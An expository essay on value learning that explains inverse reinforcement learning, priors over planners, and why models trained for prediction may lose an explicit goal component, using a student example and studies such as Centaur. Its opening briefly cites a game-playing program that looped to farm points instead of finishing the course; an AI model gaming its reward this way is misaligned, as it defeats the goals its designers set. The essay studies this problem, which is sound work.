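# Priors over models of human goals, and why value learning drifts toward simulating the whole person

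## What value learning needs from a model of a person

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence about them, and then act on it. The evidence can be their choices, their answers to questions, or a record of how they do a task. Researchers turned to this idea partly because goals written by hand tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A program with the game's score as its goal never finished the course and instead used a bug to pile up points by crashing round in circles.

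To infer a person's goal, a system needs a model of that person. Some models include a goal component, a part that represents what she wants and that the rest of the system can read and use. Others predict her behaviour almost perfectly without one. Which kind the system learns depends on the data, what its designer rewards, and its prior, which is the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data.

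For example, a student named Mara wants to pass an exam. She faces 20 kinds of evening, which differ in things such as how tired she is, whether friends are in town, and where her phone is. On each, she can either study or watch videos. She studies on 16 of them and watches videos on the 4 when her phone is near. Anyone who knows her goal can see that those four evenings are lapses, but a learner has only her 20 choices.

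### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), presented the first machine-learning algorithms for this problem.

*S* is a set of situations (the literature calls them states), and *A* is a set of actions. A rule specifies how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. A policy, π, is a full description of what a person would do in every situation. Mara's policy is a list of 20 entries, one of 2²⁰ (about a million) possible lists. A reward function, *R*, gives a score to each pair of situation and action and represents what someone wants. Mara's true reward function might score studying at 1 and videos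 at 0 on every evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect the reward to the behaviour with a planner, *p*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward. A human planner also includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and tendency to be distracted by a nearby phone. A pair (*p*, *R*) is a decomposition of the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The learner observes π, or samples from it, but doesn't know *p* or *R*.

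The first algorithms removed one of the unknowns by assuming that the person acts optimally. Even under this assumption, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given policy. For example, a reward function that scores every action at zero makes all policies, including Mara's, equally good. They called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by choosing rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

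In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and weighing them by Bayes' rule. For observed choices *D*,

P(*R* | *D*) = P(*D* | *R*) P(*R*) / P(*D*).

The term P(*R*) is the prior over reward functions. A designer with no opinion can spread it evenly. One who expects most situations to matter little can concentrate it near zero, and one who expects a few valuable destinations can concentrate it at the high and low ends. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the older Ng and Russell algorithm relies on an unstated prior: when given a complete and optimal policy, it returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior concentrated near zero.

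The likelihood, P(*D* | *R*), is the probability that the person would have made these choices if *R* were her reward function. Nobody can compute it without a planner. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person is trying to maximise her total reward and that her policy stays fixed over time, and they set

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(α *Q*\*(*s*, *a*, *R*)).

Here *Q*\* is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts optimally from then on. The number α expresses confidence in her competence. At zero she picks at random, and as α grows her choices approach optimal. This is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability and otherwise err at random. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model, but Bayes' rule does not require it. *Walking the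 Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each model of the expert results in a different likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) used planners with false beliefs and planners with a pull toward immediate rewards. Because of that pull, a walker who intends to pass a donut shop stops there once she is close.

Mara's case shows how much depends on the planner. Suppose each evening is independent of the others, the better option scores 1 and the worse one 0, and α is 2. A Boltzmann-rational Mara then takes the better option with a probability of about 88 percent. Her twenty choices have the following probabilities under three hypotheses.

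| Reward function | Planner | Probability of the 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Studying is better on all 20 evenings | Boltzmann | about 0.00003 |
| Studying is better on 16, videos on the 4 with the phone near | Boltzmann | about 0.08 |
| Studying is better on all 20 evenings | Boltzmann, but with the odds reversed when the phone is near | about 0.08 |

With the planner fixed as Boltzmann, the choices favour the reward that likes videos by a factor of e⁸, roughly 3,000. Allow a planner that lapses near a phone, and the exam reward draws level exactly. Further observation of the same evenings widens the gap between the top row and the other two, but it never separates the bottom two rows, because they assign the same probability to everything Mara does. Armstrong and Mindermann write the general difficulty as

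P(π | *R*) = Σₚ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

a sum over all planners that has no value until someone supplies P(*p*), a prior over ways of being irrational. They go on to prove that a general preference for simple explanations does not fill the gap.

### Why a forecast is not enough

A designer who only needs to forecast Mara's evenings can check any model against what Mara does and keep the most accurate one, regardless of what the model contains. But a system that acts on Mara's behalf needs *R* itself, and nobody can give it correct examples of *R* to train on, because that would require already knowing what Mara wants.

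An accurate forecast is enough for imitation. An assistant that copies Mara will study with her on 16 evenings and open the videos on 4. To do better, it needs to know that only those four evenings were mistakes, which it can't learn from the forecast. In a post included in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model leads to human mimicry and no farther. Whatever inverse reinforcement learning adds comes from its model of the person's errors, which he calls "the main affair", because that model determines which parts of her behaviour the system should throw out.

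A goal also transfers to new situations better than a list of habits. Ramachandran and Amir give this as the reason to learn a reward function even when the aim is only to do the expert's job, because an algorithm can work out a new policy from the same reward when the environment changes. If Mara starts spending evenings in a library, the list of 20 has no entry for the library, but an algorithm can still use the exam reward to predict what she will do there.

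*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception to the rule that imitators can at best match their sources. Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on chess games from the site Lichess, letting each network see only players below a rating ceiling. The networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when sampled at a low temperature, which makes a network play its most probable move nearly every time. This amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. In an idealised setting where every expert is equally likely to supply each answer, they proved that faithful imitation without low-temperature sampling never beats the best expert. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its sources, which they link to a lack of diversity in its data.

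Voting removes errors that differ from one occasion or person to the next. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew a fifth of a body of facts and erred independently on the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. But they note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help. Mara's lapses also recur from one evening to the next. When her phone is near, her most probable choice is videos, so a vote across those evenings favors videos over studying for the exam. Adding other students to the data won't change that if most of them also give in when a phone is near.

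The same distinction applies to training language models. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats aligning these models as inverse reinforcement learning, with neural reward models built from human data. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out that plain fine-tuning on expert answers teaches a model to reproduce the answers but recovers no objective that anyone could inspect. Their method, PARED, trains a classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own based on eight measured properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and uses the classifier's output as a reward. With 4,000 demonstrations, a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way won 79.0 percent of decided comparisons against its original version. Further training on the PARED reward raised that to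 85.8 percent.

So demonstrations contain more information than copying extracts. But the PARED reward measures resemblance to the expert. Anyone can see which properties it favours, and if the expert has a consistent bad habit that the eight properties register, the reward will favour that too. A reward can therefore be explicit without explaining what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### The easy goal inference problem

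Unlimited data and computing power would not obviously remove these difficulties. Christiano posed a problem in which the learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open. He thought it was hard even for a human who makes simple decisions in a toy universe, and Mara's twenty evenings are a very small example of such a universe.

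Even asking Mara what she wants requires a model of her mistakes. The complete policy already contains her answers, since it covers what she would say to any question in any circumstances, but using them means deciding that they are better evidence than how she spends her evenings. Rohin Shah, who edited the Forum's sequence, responded to a similar proposal in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*. He said that it is itself a model of mistakes, in which everything people do may be mistaken except what they report about how they want their lives to go. He thought this better than most such models but still open to error, since people can be wrong about that too.

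Christiano is pessimistic because he thinks a realistic model of human mistakes would be very hard to specify. Existing models are very simple, typically random noise with a tilt toward better actions. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and it is unclear whether there is any fact about what a "perfect" version of a given human would do. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what value learning is meant to find. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't find the error model either, because it is judged on predictive accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the part of a decision that serves the person's goals from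 the part that is a mistake. He allows that cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

He also expected that ordinary progress in AI would bring good predictions of human behaviour without solving any of this, and he has been right about prediction. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models (geometric means, calculated from the published log-likelihoods).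 Unlike some of the models it beat, such as prospect theory, Centaur has no labelled term for how much a person values an outcome. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that it is a model of behaviour "sans cognition", with no explicit mechanism. Their objection is about psychological theory, but a value learner looking for a person's goal in Centaur would also find no explicit mechanism that represents it. Scoring a learner on accuracy alone pushes it toward models of this type.

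### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much of this matters depends on how much the system is supposed to learn. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. A narrow learner learns the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what she would recognise as slips, but it does not take a wildly different course for the sake of her deeper values.

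For Mara, the narrow goal is to get through the material before the exam. The ambitious goal would include how much the exam matters compared with sleep, friends and the career it leads to, and what she would think of all these in thirty years. Christiano doubts that, in many such cases, there is any unified fact about what a person wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning has had its successes in narrow learning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a reward whose near-optimal policy closely mimics demonstrated behaviour. In a small enough domain, people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. That is enough for driving from one place to another, but Christiano does not expect it to be enough for designing a city or running a company. He still defends the narrow approach and thinks researchers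 have dismissed it too quickly. People have robust instrumental goals, such as staying in control of the systems they deploy, and a narrow learner could use its full capability to serve those goals. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors and leave the large questions to them.

Shah uses the word "narrow" differently from Christiano. In *What is narrow value learning?* he counts any method that produces wanted behaviour within some domain, including imitation, whether or not it represents a preference. A system that copies Mara's evenings meets his definition if copying is what she asked for. To meet Christiano's, it must have learned what she is trying to get done, which takes a goal component even in a domain of twenty evenings. Mara's phone also shows that a narrow domain does not guarantee simple errors, since hers are few but systematic.

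### What makes a goal component usable

First, the model needs a component that represents the person's goal. A table of Mara's twenty choices predicts all of them but has no such component. An assistant searching the table for her goal would find only "study" and "videos".

The goal also has to affect the model's predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an "indifferent" planner, which returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. It reproduces Mara's evenings equally well when paired with the exam reward or with the opposite reward, under which she wants to fail. This model includes a goal, but observation can't identify it, because evidence can change beliefs about *R* only if different values of *R* lead to different forecasts. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the prior weights on the candidate rewards unchanged. A designer can test for this fault by altering the reward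 and checking whether any forecast changes.

The rest of the system also has to be able to find the person's goals in the model. When a designer writes *p* and *R* as separate objects, the planning code can get a usable score directly from *R*. A large network that has learned to forecast Mara may well contain something that functions as her wish to pass, but spread across many weights and mixed up with facts about exams and phones. The planning code has nothing to maximise until someone locates that wish and translates it into scores for situations and actions.

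A component can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. The reward function in the middle row of the table above exists, is plainly visible, and every forecast depends on it, but it represents Mara as preferring videos whenever her phone is near. An assistant that adopted it would find nothing in her week to correct.

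## Why better prediction leads toward simulating the whole person

A learner can improve its forecasts of Mara by changing the reward function, for example by assuming that she prefers videos whenever her phone is near. It can also drop the reward function and describe her in more detail. A longer description may predict better, but a prior that favours simplicity gives it less weight. We can measure both effects in bits and so calculate when the improvement in prediction outweighs the lower prior weight.

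### Counting in bits

When a model gives probability *q* to what a person then does, its loss on that choice is log₂(1/*q*) bits. The loss is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty forecast and about 10 bits for a forecast that gave the actual choice one chance in a thousand. The losses over a whole record add up to log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability the model gave the whole record. *P* is also the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so a low total loss means a high likelihood.

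Description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down, supplies the prior. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. The hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is then the one with the smallest total

*L* + *n*ℓ,

where *L* is its description length, *n* is the number of observed choices and ℓ is its average loss per choice. The description counts once, however long the record, while the loss recurs with every choice. A longer but more accurate model 2 therefore overtakes model 1 after

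*n*\* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

choices.

In Mara's case, model 1 is goal-shaped, meaning it predicts her behavior using a goal component, here the exam reward, and a planner, here a Boltzmann planner that doesn't account for phones. Its best prediction is an 80 percent chance that she studies on any given evening, which corresponds to an α of about 1.4. Its log loss is 0.32 bits on each evening she studies and 2.32 bits on each evening she doesn't, for an average of 0.72 bits.

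Model 2 is a whole-person simulation. It predicts her behaviour by reproducing the detailed process behind it, including attention, fatigue, habit and the pull of a lit screen, and has no component marked as her goals. Suppose it assigns 99 percent probability to its forecast every evening and is right 99 percent of the time. Its average loss is then 0.08 bits per choice, which is 0.64 bits less than the goal-shaped model's. If the extra detail takes a million bits to write down, about 125 kilobytes, the simulation overtakes the goal-shaped model after about 1.6 million choices.

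At one choice an evening, that is more than 4,000 years. Other improvements take far fewer bits. A complete list of what Mara does on her 20 kinds of evening takes 20 bits, one for each entry, and saves that many after about 32 evenings. A rule that predicts videos whenever the phone is near might take 10 bits and save that many after 16. Any sensible learner would adopt the phone rule long before it could justify a simulation, and the simulation would then have to improve on a better model. If the exam reward plus the phone rule gets the loss down to 0.10 bits, the simulation saves only about 0.02 bits a choice and needs some 50 million choices to make up for its extra length.

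Small corrections don't ensure that the learner gets the goal right, though. The phone rule saves the same number of bits whether the learner stores it in the planner as a lapse, in the reward as a taste for videos, or separately as a habit. With more data, the learner can add corrections for tiredness, visiting friends and the night after a bad mark, each as soon as it saves more bits than it takes to describe. After enough of them, the planner amounts to a detailed account of how Mara comes to act, and the reward function adds little to the forecast. So a learner can reach something close to a simulation one correction at a time, without ever having to add a million bits at once.

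This argument depends on misspecification, meaning that the true process lies outside the set of models the learner considers. If some computationally feasible combination of planner and reward described Mara exactly, its only remaining loss would come from real randomness in her behaviour, and no simulation could predict her better. The goal-shaped model predicts less accurately than a simulation because its planner is a simplification, which keeps causing errors as more data arrive.

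### Pooling data over many people

Designers usually train a model on many people at once rather than on one student's evenings. Much of what a simulation of Mara needs to contain is also true of other people, such as how sleep affects attention, how habits form, and why a phone on the desk is hard to ignore. The model has to store that shared information only once.

If the shared part takes *S* bits, the details particular to each person take *c* bits, and the data cover *N* people, then the detailed model overtakes the goal-shaped one when each person has supplied

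(*S*/*N* + *c*) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

choices. Here are the results with a shared part of a million bits, 200 bits of personal detail and the original saving of 0.64 bits a choice. The figure of 200 is only an illustration.

| People in the data | Shared cost per person, in bits | Choices needed from each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 470 |
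| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 310 |

When a million people share one description of human nature, it adds almost nothing to the length of each person's model, and only the personal detail remains. If every click or typed word counts as a choice, a person can supply 310 choices in an afternoon.

Pooling removes most of the length penalty on simulations, which was their main disadvantage. It doesn't favour simulations as such, because it also reduces the penalty on goal-shaped models that use a shared planner with realistic human biases.

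Pooled data also tend to leave out the evidence that would identify a goal. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post in the same Alignment Forum sequence as Christiano's, note that internet services hold short snapshots of very many people but seldom a continuous history of one person. Econometricians have long known that individual behaviour is hard to infer from snapshots. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between polls of different voters, 2 percent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 percent may have switched to her while 4 percent left. Similarly, two people who act differently today may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Some companies hold long records of individuals, but only of what they do online. Such a record would probably show a student reading course notes most days, but might well miss the exam the student passed and the internship that followed.

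### Ninety-nine dull days

A person's goal may affect very few of her recorded choices. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly represents the goal and how the task leads to it could predict all 100. But small errors in that representation are enough to bring it below 99, and then the model with the wrong reward predicts better.

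Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives 99 percent to its forecast each day. Over the 100 days it loses about 8 bits, most of them on the last day. A goal model that gives 98 percent to each forecast and is never wrong loses about 3 bits, so the evidence clearly favours it. But if it is wrong on two days, perhaps because it misjudges when she takes a break, it loses about 14 bits, and the evidence favours the wrong reward by a factor of about 67. Observing more people like her makes this worse, because each one adds another 6 bits in favour of the wrong reward.

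The mistake becomes visible when circumstances change. If someone offers her a shortcut to the goal, the model with the wrong reward predicts that she will turn it down and continue the boring task. An assistant built on that model would find her more boring tasks to do. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100, and taking particular care to get them right, but this requires someone to know in advance which predictions those are.

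They also consider the objection that real behaviour is much richer than a string of days marked "dull task". People studying for an exam, unlike people who read textbooks for pleasure, skip chapters that won't be tested and speed up as the date approaches. A model that captured the goal could predict these details, so given enough of them, it should predict behaviour better than a model that didn't.

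Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but give a historical reason for doubt. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside phrases, so a language model that builds such trees should predict text better than one that doesn't. But the most successful models at the time essentially predicted each word from the few before it, while tree-based models either did worse or never caught on. This is probably because the tree matters for prediction only in uncommon cases, such as when a long clause separates a verb from its subject, and getting those right improves the average score very little.

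The transformer networks behind today's language models have no built-in grammar component either, but they handle long-distance agreement well, so they must represent something that functions as a grammar. If the analogy holds, a predictor could one day have to represent goals to capture the fine detail of human behaviour, yet have no separate goal component that anyone could read.

### What becomes of the goal component

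Training a value learner to predict better can leave it with no goal component. This is likely when the learner can use any form of model and its data cover a limited range of situations. A designer can detect the problem by changing the stakes. For example, if the university cancels the exam, a model based only on habit will still predict 16 evenings of study.

A model can also have a reward component that has no effect on its predictions, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. This can happen gradually if a designer requires a reward component but lets the planner grow until it can produce Mara's behaviour by itself. The prior or the random initialization then determines the reward, so two training runs can produce identical forecasts but completely different accounts of what Mara wants. An assistant that pursues this reward will still behave purposefully, which makes the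 fault harder to notice than a missing goal.

Finally, the goal can be spread through the model, with no part labeled as the goal. Mara's brain contains something that functions as a wish to pass, so a simulation detailed enough to predict her in unfamiliar situations will probably have to reproduce it. Such a model would predict that she studies on fewer evenings once the exam is cancelled, but finding the goal inside it is a separate research problem.

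A model that has to predict a wider range of situations is more likely to contain something that functions as a goal, because habits alone stop being enough. As its predictions improve, a learner that had no goal component may therefore develop one that nobody can find.

### Adding the goal afterwards

A designer might accept the best available predictor and add a rule telling the system to treat one object in it, Mara, as an agent with desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. You attribute beliefs and desires to something and work out what it would do if it had them, as people constantly do with one another. The machine would predict Mara this way and use its own methods for the rest of the world.

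The plan fails because desires are about things in the world. Mara wants to pass an exam, and "exam" and "pass" are concepts from the same human-scale description of the world as "want". A model trained only to predict its inputs may not contain either concept. It might represent exam week as a change in typing speed, library door counts and the hours at which lights go off. A reward function has to score something, and if no state of the model corresponds to passing, the added rule can't represent her wish.

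The description in terms of goals therefore has to cover Mara's surroundings as well as Mara. It represents lecture notes as something she can study, and a phone as something she can pick up or leave in another room. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action "affordances". Adding this description to the predictor means adding a second model of the whole world, organised around what she can do in it.

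The designer then has to train this second model. Training it for accuracy would defeat the purpose, because the most accurate model is the one the system already has. Training it for accuracy within a limit on size or computing time may not produce a human way of seeing people either, as the next section discusses. People's own psychological theories have changed a lot over the centuries, which suggests that prediction alone doesn't single out one of them. Evidence about how people understand each other has to come from people themselves. The model also needs enough detail to describe Mara accurately, but not so much that it stops using wants and beliefs to do so.

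A value learner may also fail to separate the person from her surroundings. Many value-learning schemes assume that an agent produced the observed behaviour and try to infer that agent's goal, but everything that influenced the behaviour helped produce it. Mara's four video evenings depend on her, on the friends who send her links, and on a recommendation system that selects the next clip. A learner that can model only one small agent may settle on something roughly the size of Mara, but one with more capacity may predict better by treating Mara and the video app as a single system, and the goal that best fits that system could be time spent watching. More capacity makes the problem worse because predictive accuracy alone doesn't favour drawing the boundary around the human. Someone therefore has to specify that the human is the part that matters.

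### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, a model built on 10 million human choices, is the closest thing to a large-scale test of how far prediction can go without a marked goal. Binz and colleagues started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged, added 0.15 percent as many new ones, and trained only these for five days on a single graphics processor. Only the participants' responses counted toward the training score, so training rewarded only predicting what people did. They then tested the model on the 10 percent of participants they had held back.

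Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.13 lower than that of the specialised cognitive models, while the loss for Llama without the extra training was only 0.02 higher than theirs. If these figures use natural logarithms, Centaur's margin is about 0.19 bits per choice, or roughly 2 million bits if it held over the whole dataset. Centaur's roughly 105 million added parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 1.7 billion bits, hundreds of times more than they save.

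Under a strict simplicity prior, then, Centaur would lose. The raw parameter count overstates its description length, since trained parameters usually compress well, but the gap is very large. Centaur wins anyway because ordinary training doesn't penalize length in this way. Researchers keep the model that best predicts people it has not seen, and size counts against a model only if it makes the predictions worse. The project also started with Llama's 70 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This pooling, on the largest scale available, brought Llama almost level with models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks, even before any fine-tuning. So in practice, training favors detailed predictors more strongly than the Mara calculation suggests.

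Orr and colleagues treat Centaur's size as a fault. They count 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data and argue that a model this flexible is not tied to any particular account of the mind. In their view, Centaur could learn to reproduce data in which memories become easier to recall as time passes, or habits grow stronger without reward, though no serious theory of cognition allows either. This is a serious complaint against a theory of cognition, but a company that only wanted forecasts could ignore it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, whose creators take its reproduction of behaviour as a sign that its internal processes resemble human cognition.

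One argument for learning goals was that they carry over to new situations better than habits do. Binz and colleagues tested in several ways how well Centaur carries over to new situations. In one test, participants faced a familiar decision problem retold with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a cognitive model. Another test used a gambling task with three options, when the closest tasks in the training data had two. Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the cognitive model. Centaur also beat plain Llama on logical reasoning, a subject they had kept out of the training data.

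Explicitly learning the value of each option did not give the cognitive model an advantage in the magic-carpet test. But the experiments tell participants what to aim for, usually points, and the cognitive models take that goal as given. None of the tests required a model to infer an unknown goal and use it to predict behaviour in a new setting, which is where a goal component ought to be most useful.

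Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, question whether Centaur simulates people. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from her choices so far from generating a whole sequence of choices without her record. In their example task, one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds switch after 50 trials. A rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed, high probability predicts a typical participant quite well, because its errors come mainly around the switch. When the same rule generates the choices itself, it tends to stay with its first option and never adapts. As in the case of the 99 dull days, the behaviour that reveals what the person is after takes up a tiny part of the record.

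Centaur showed a milder form of the fault. It predicted choices in this task better than plain Llama, but when it played on its own it adapted to the switch less well, and in some runs not at all. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from human participants. In a second gambling task, which did use human data, Centaur predicted about as well as a specialised model, but its own play lacked the well-known human tendency to explore more when there are more turns left to use what one learns. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, the specialised model beat it at both prediction and generation.

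Binz and colleagues had reported something different for the second task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. They measured average reward and a fitted exploration score, while the other group measured the share of optimal choices at each stage, so both sets of results could be correct. Together, they show that a model can resemble people on average and still behave differently from them over the course of a task.

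Training rewards whatever best predicts the next recorded choice, so better prediction does not necessarily lead to simulating the whole person. A faithful simulation of Mara is one way to predict her choices, but a model that relies heavily on her recent behaviour is another. The second is a poor substitute for anyone who wants to know what she would do in circumstances she has never met.

### Simulations of particular people

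Centaur predicts participants from their earlier choices in the same experiment. Other researchers have tried to simulate named individuals across many questions. The best-known attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and views. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and told it to answer as that person.

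*Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises the original 2024 results: the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts such as age, sex and race reached about 70 percent on the same scale. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using a much newer model (Claude Opus 5.5) and adding further comparisons. The table gives the raw share of survey answers that each method predicted correctly.

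| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants, demographics only | 62.2% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants, interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

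Knowing someone's demographics barely improved on guessing the most popular answer. Personal detail added about 12 points. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0 percent with the interview and survey before any special training, and 75.2 percent after training on how other participants had answered the same questions. With demographics alone, it scored only 62.2 percent after the same training. This fits the pooling formula's division into a shared part and a personal part. Learning from other people improves the forecast for Mara a good deal, provided the model also has a detailed record of Mara.

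The gains did not extend to decisions about money. Participants also played five economic games with real stakes, such as splitting a sum with a stranger or contributing to a common fund. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that maximises earnings, and neither richer information nor further training corrected this. A value learner needs to predict what people do when something is at stake at least as much as what they say about themselves, but the two-hour interview improved only forecasts of what they say.

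In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much smaller benefits from personal data. They simulated people using their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics, 0.734 for the bare language model and 0.629 for random answers. The full simulations were better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only 0.20, up from 0.15 with demographics alone. The full simulations were too rational as well.

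The difference is probably due partly to the questions. Park and colleagues mostly asked their simulations about the kinds of attitudes people describe in interviews and surveys, although they removed test questions that overlapped with the material the model had seen. Peng and colleagues chose new topics, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Five hundred answers about a person's personality and habits of reasoning may be of little use for predicting responses on those topics. Peng and colleagues also criticised the original interview study because its data were not public, which made it hard to judge how far the interviews already contained the answers.

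Neither project gets as far as simulating a whole person. *Identity from the Outside* describes the interview results as the strongest evidence available on whether a model can match a particular individual. It also describes this evidence as deliberately narrow, because the comparison uses recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks and doesn't follow anyone's behaviour over time.

These scores don't measure goals either. A simulated Mara might say that she wants to pass her exam and also forecast, correctly, that she will watch videos tonight. Both answers would raise the model's score. The score doesn't depend on which answer reflects what she really wants, or on whether the model produced them using anything like a goal. A model could therefore score higher with no goal component, with a goal component it doesn't use, or with a representation of her goal spread through millions of parameters.

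### Where the pull is weak

A learner that penalises description length favours short models when it has little data. If it sees only Mara's evenings, it will never have grounds for choosing a million-bit simulation. Even if it already has a shared model of human nature, it needs a lot of evidence to fill in the part specific to one person. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that 500 questionnaire answers may not be enough when the new situations differ from the old ones.

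Limited computation also weakens the pull toward simulating the whole person. The bit count measures how long a model's description is, not how much computation it takes to run, and an assistant that has to act tonight can't use a simulation that takes a week to forecast tonight's choice. Model capacity also mattered in the Centaur experiments. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six further kinds of task that were absent from its training data. It predicted people well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so only some of the time.

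Randomness in behaviour limits how well any model can predict it. Participants in the interview study agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. A predictor that is already 75 percent accurate has little room to improve, so more detail would take a very long time to make up for the complexity it adds.

Narrow tasks have a similar effect, because a short model can capture nearly everything there is to predict. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products using four expert ratings, with some experts more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this had a misfit score of 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

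Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. When they replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average, the misfit fell to 71.7. This model can be stated in a sentence, yet it matched Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, and more data of the same kind would give a learner no reason to prefer the larger model. But the short model has no term for what the person wants from a product either. It combines two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best expert.

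## Why preferring simple or fast models does not restore the goal

A prior that favours short descriptions delays whole-person simulations, because a simulation needs a lot of data to make up for its length. A designer might hope that the same prior would also identify the goal. Many combinations of planner and reward reproduce Mara's twenty evenings, and "she wants to pass, but a nearby phone distracts her" sounds simpler than most of them. If the true account of a person is usually the simplest, a learner could find Mara's goal by looking for the shortest description of her behaviour.

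Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this search does not lead to Mara's goal. As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, their learner already has Mara's complete policy, so observing her for longer would add no information.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The indifferent planner returns Mara's policy whatever reward function it is given. It fits her behaviour when paired with any reward function, so her behaviour alone rules none of them out.

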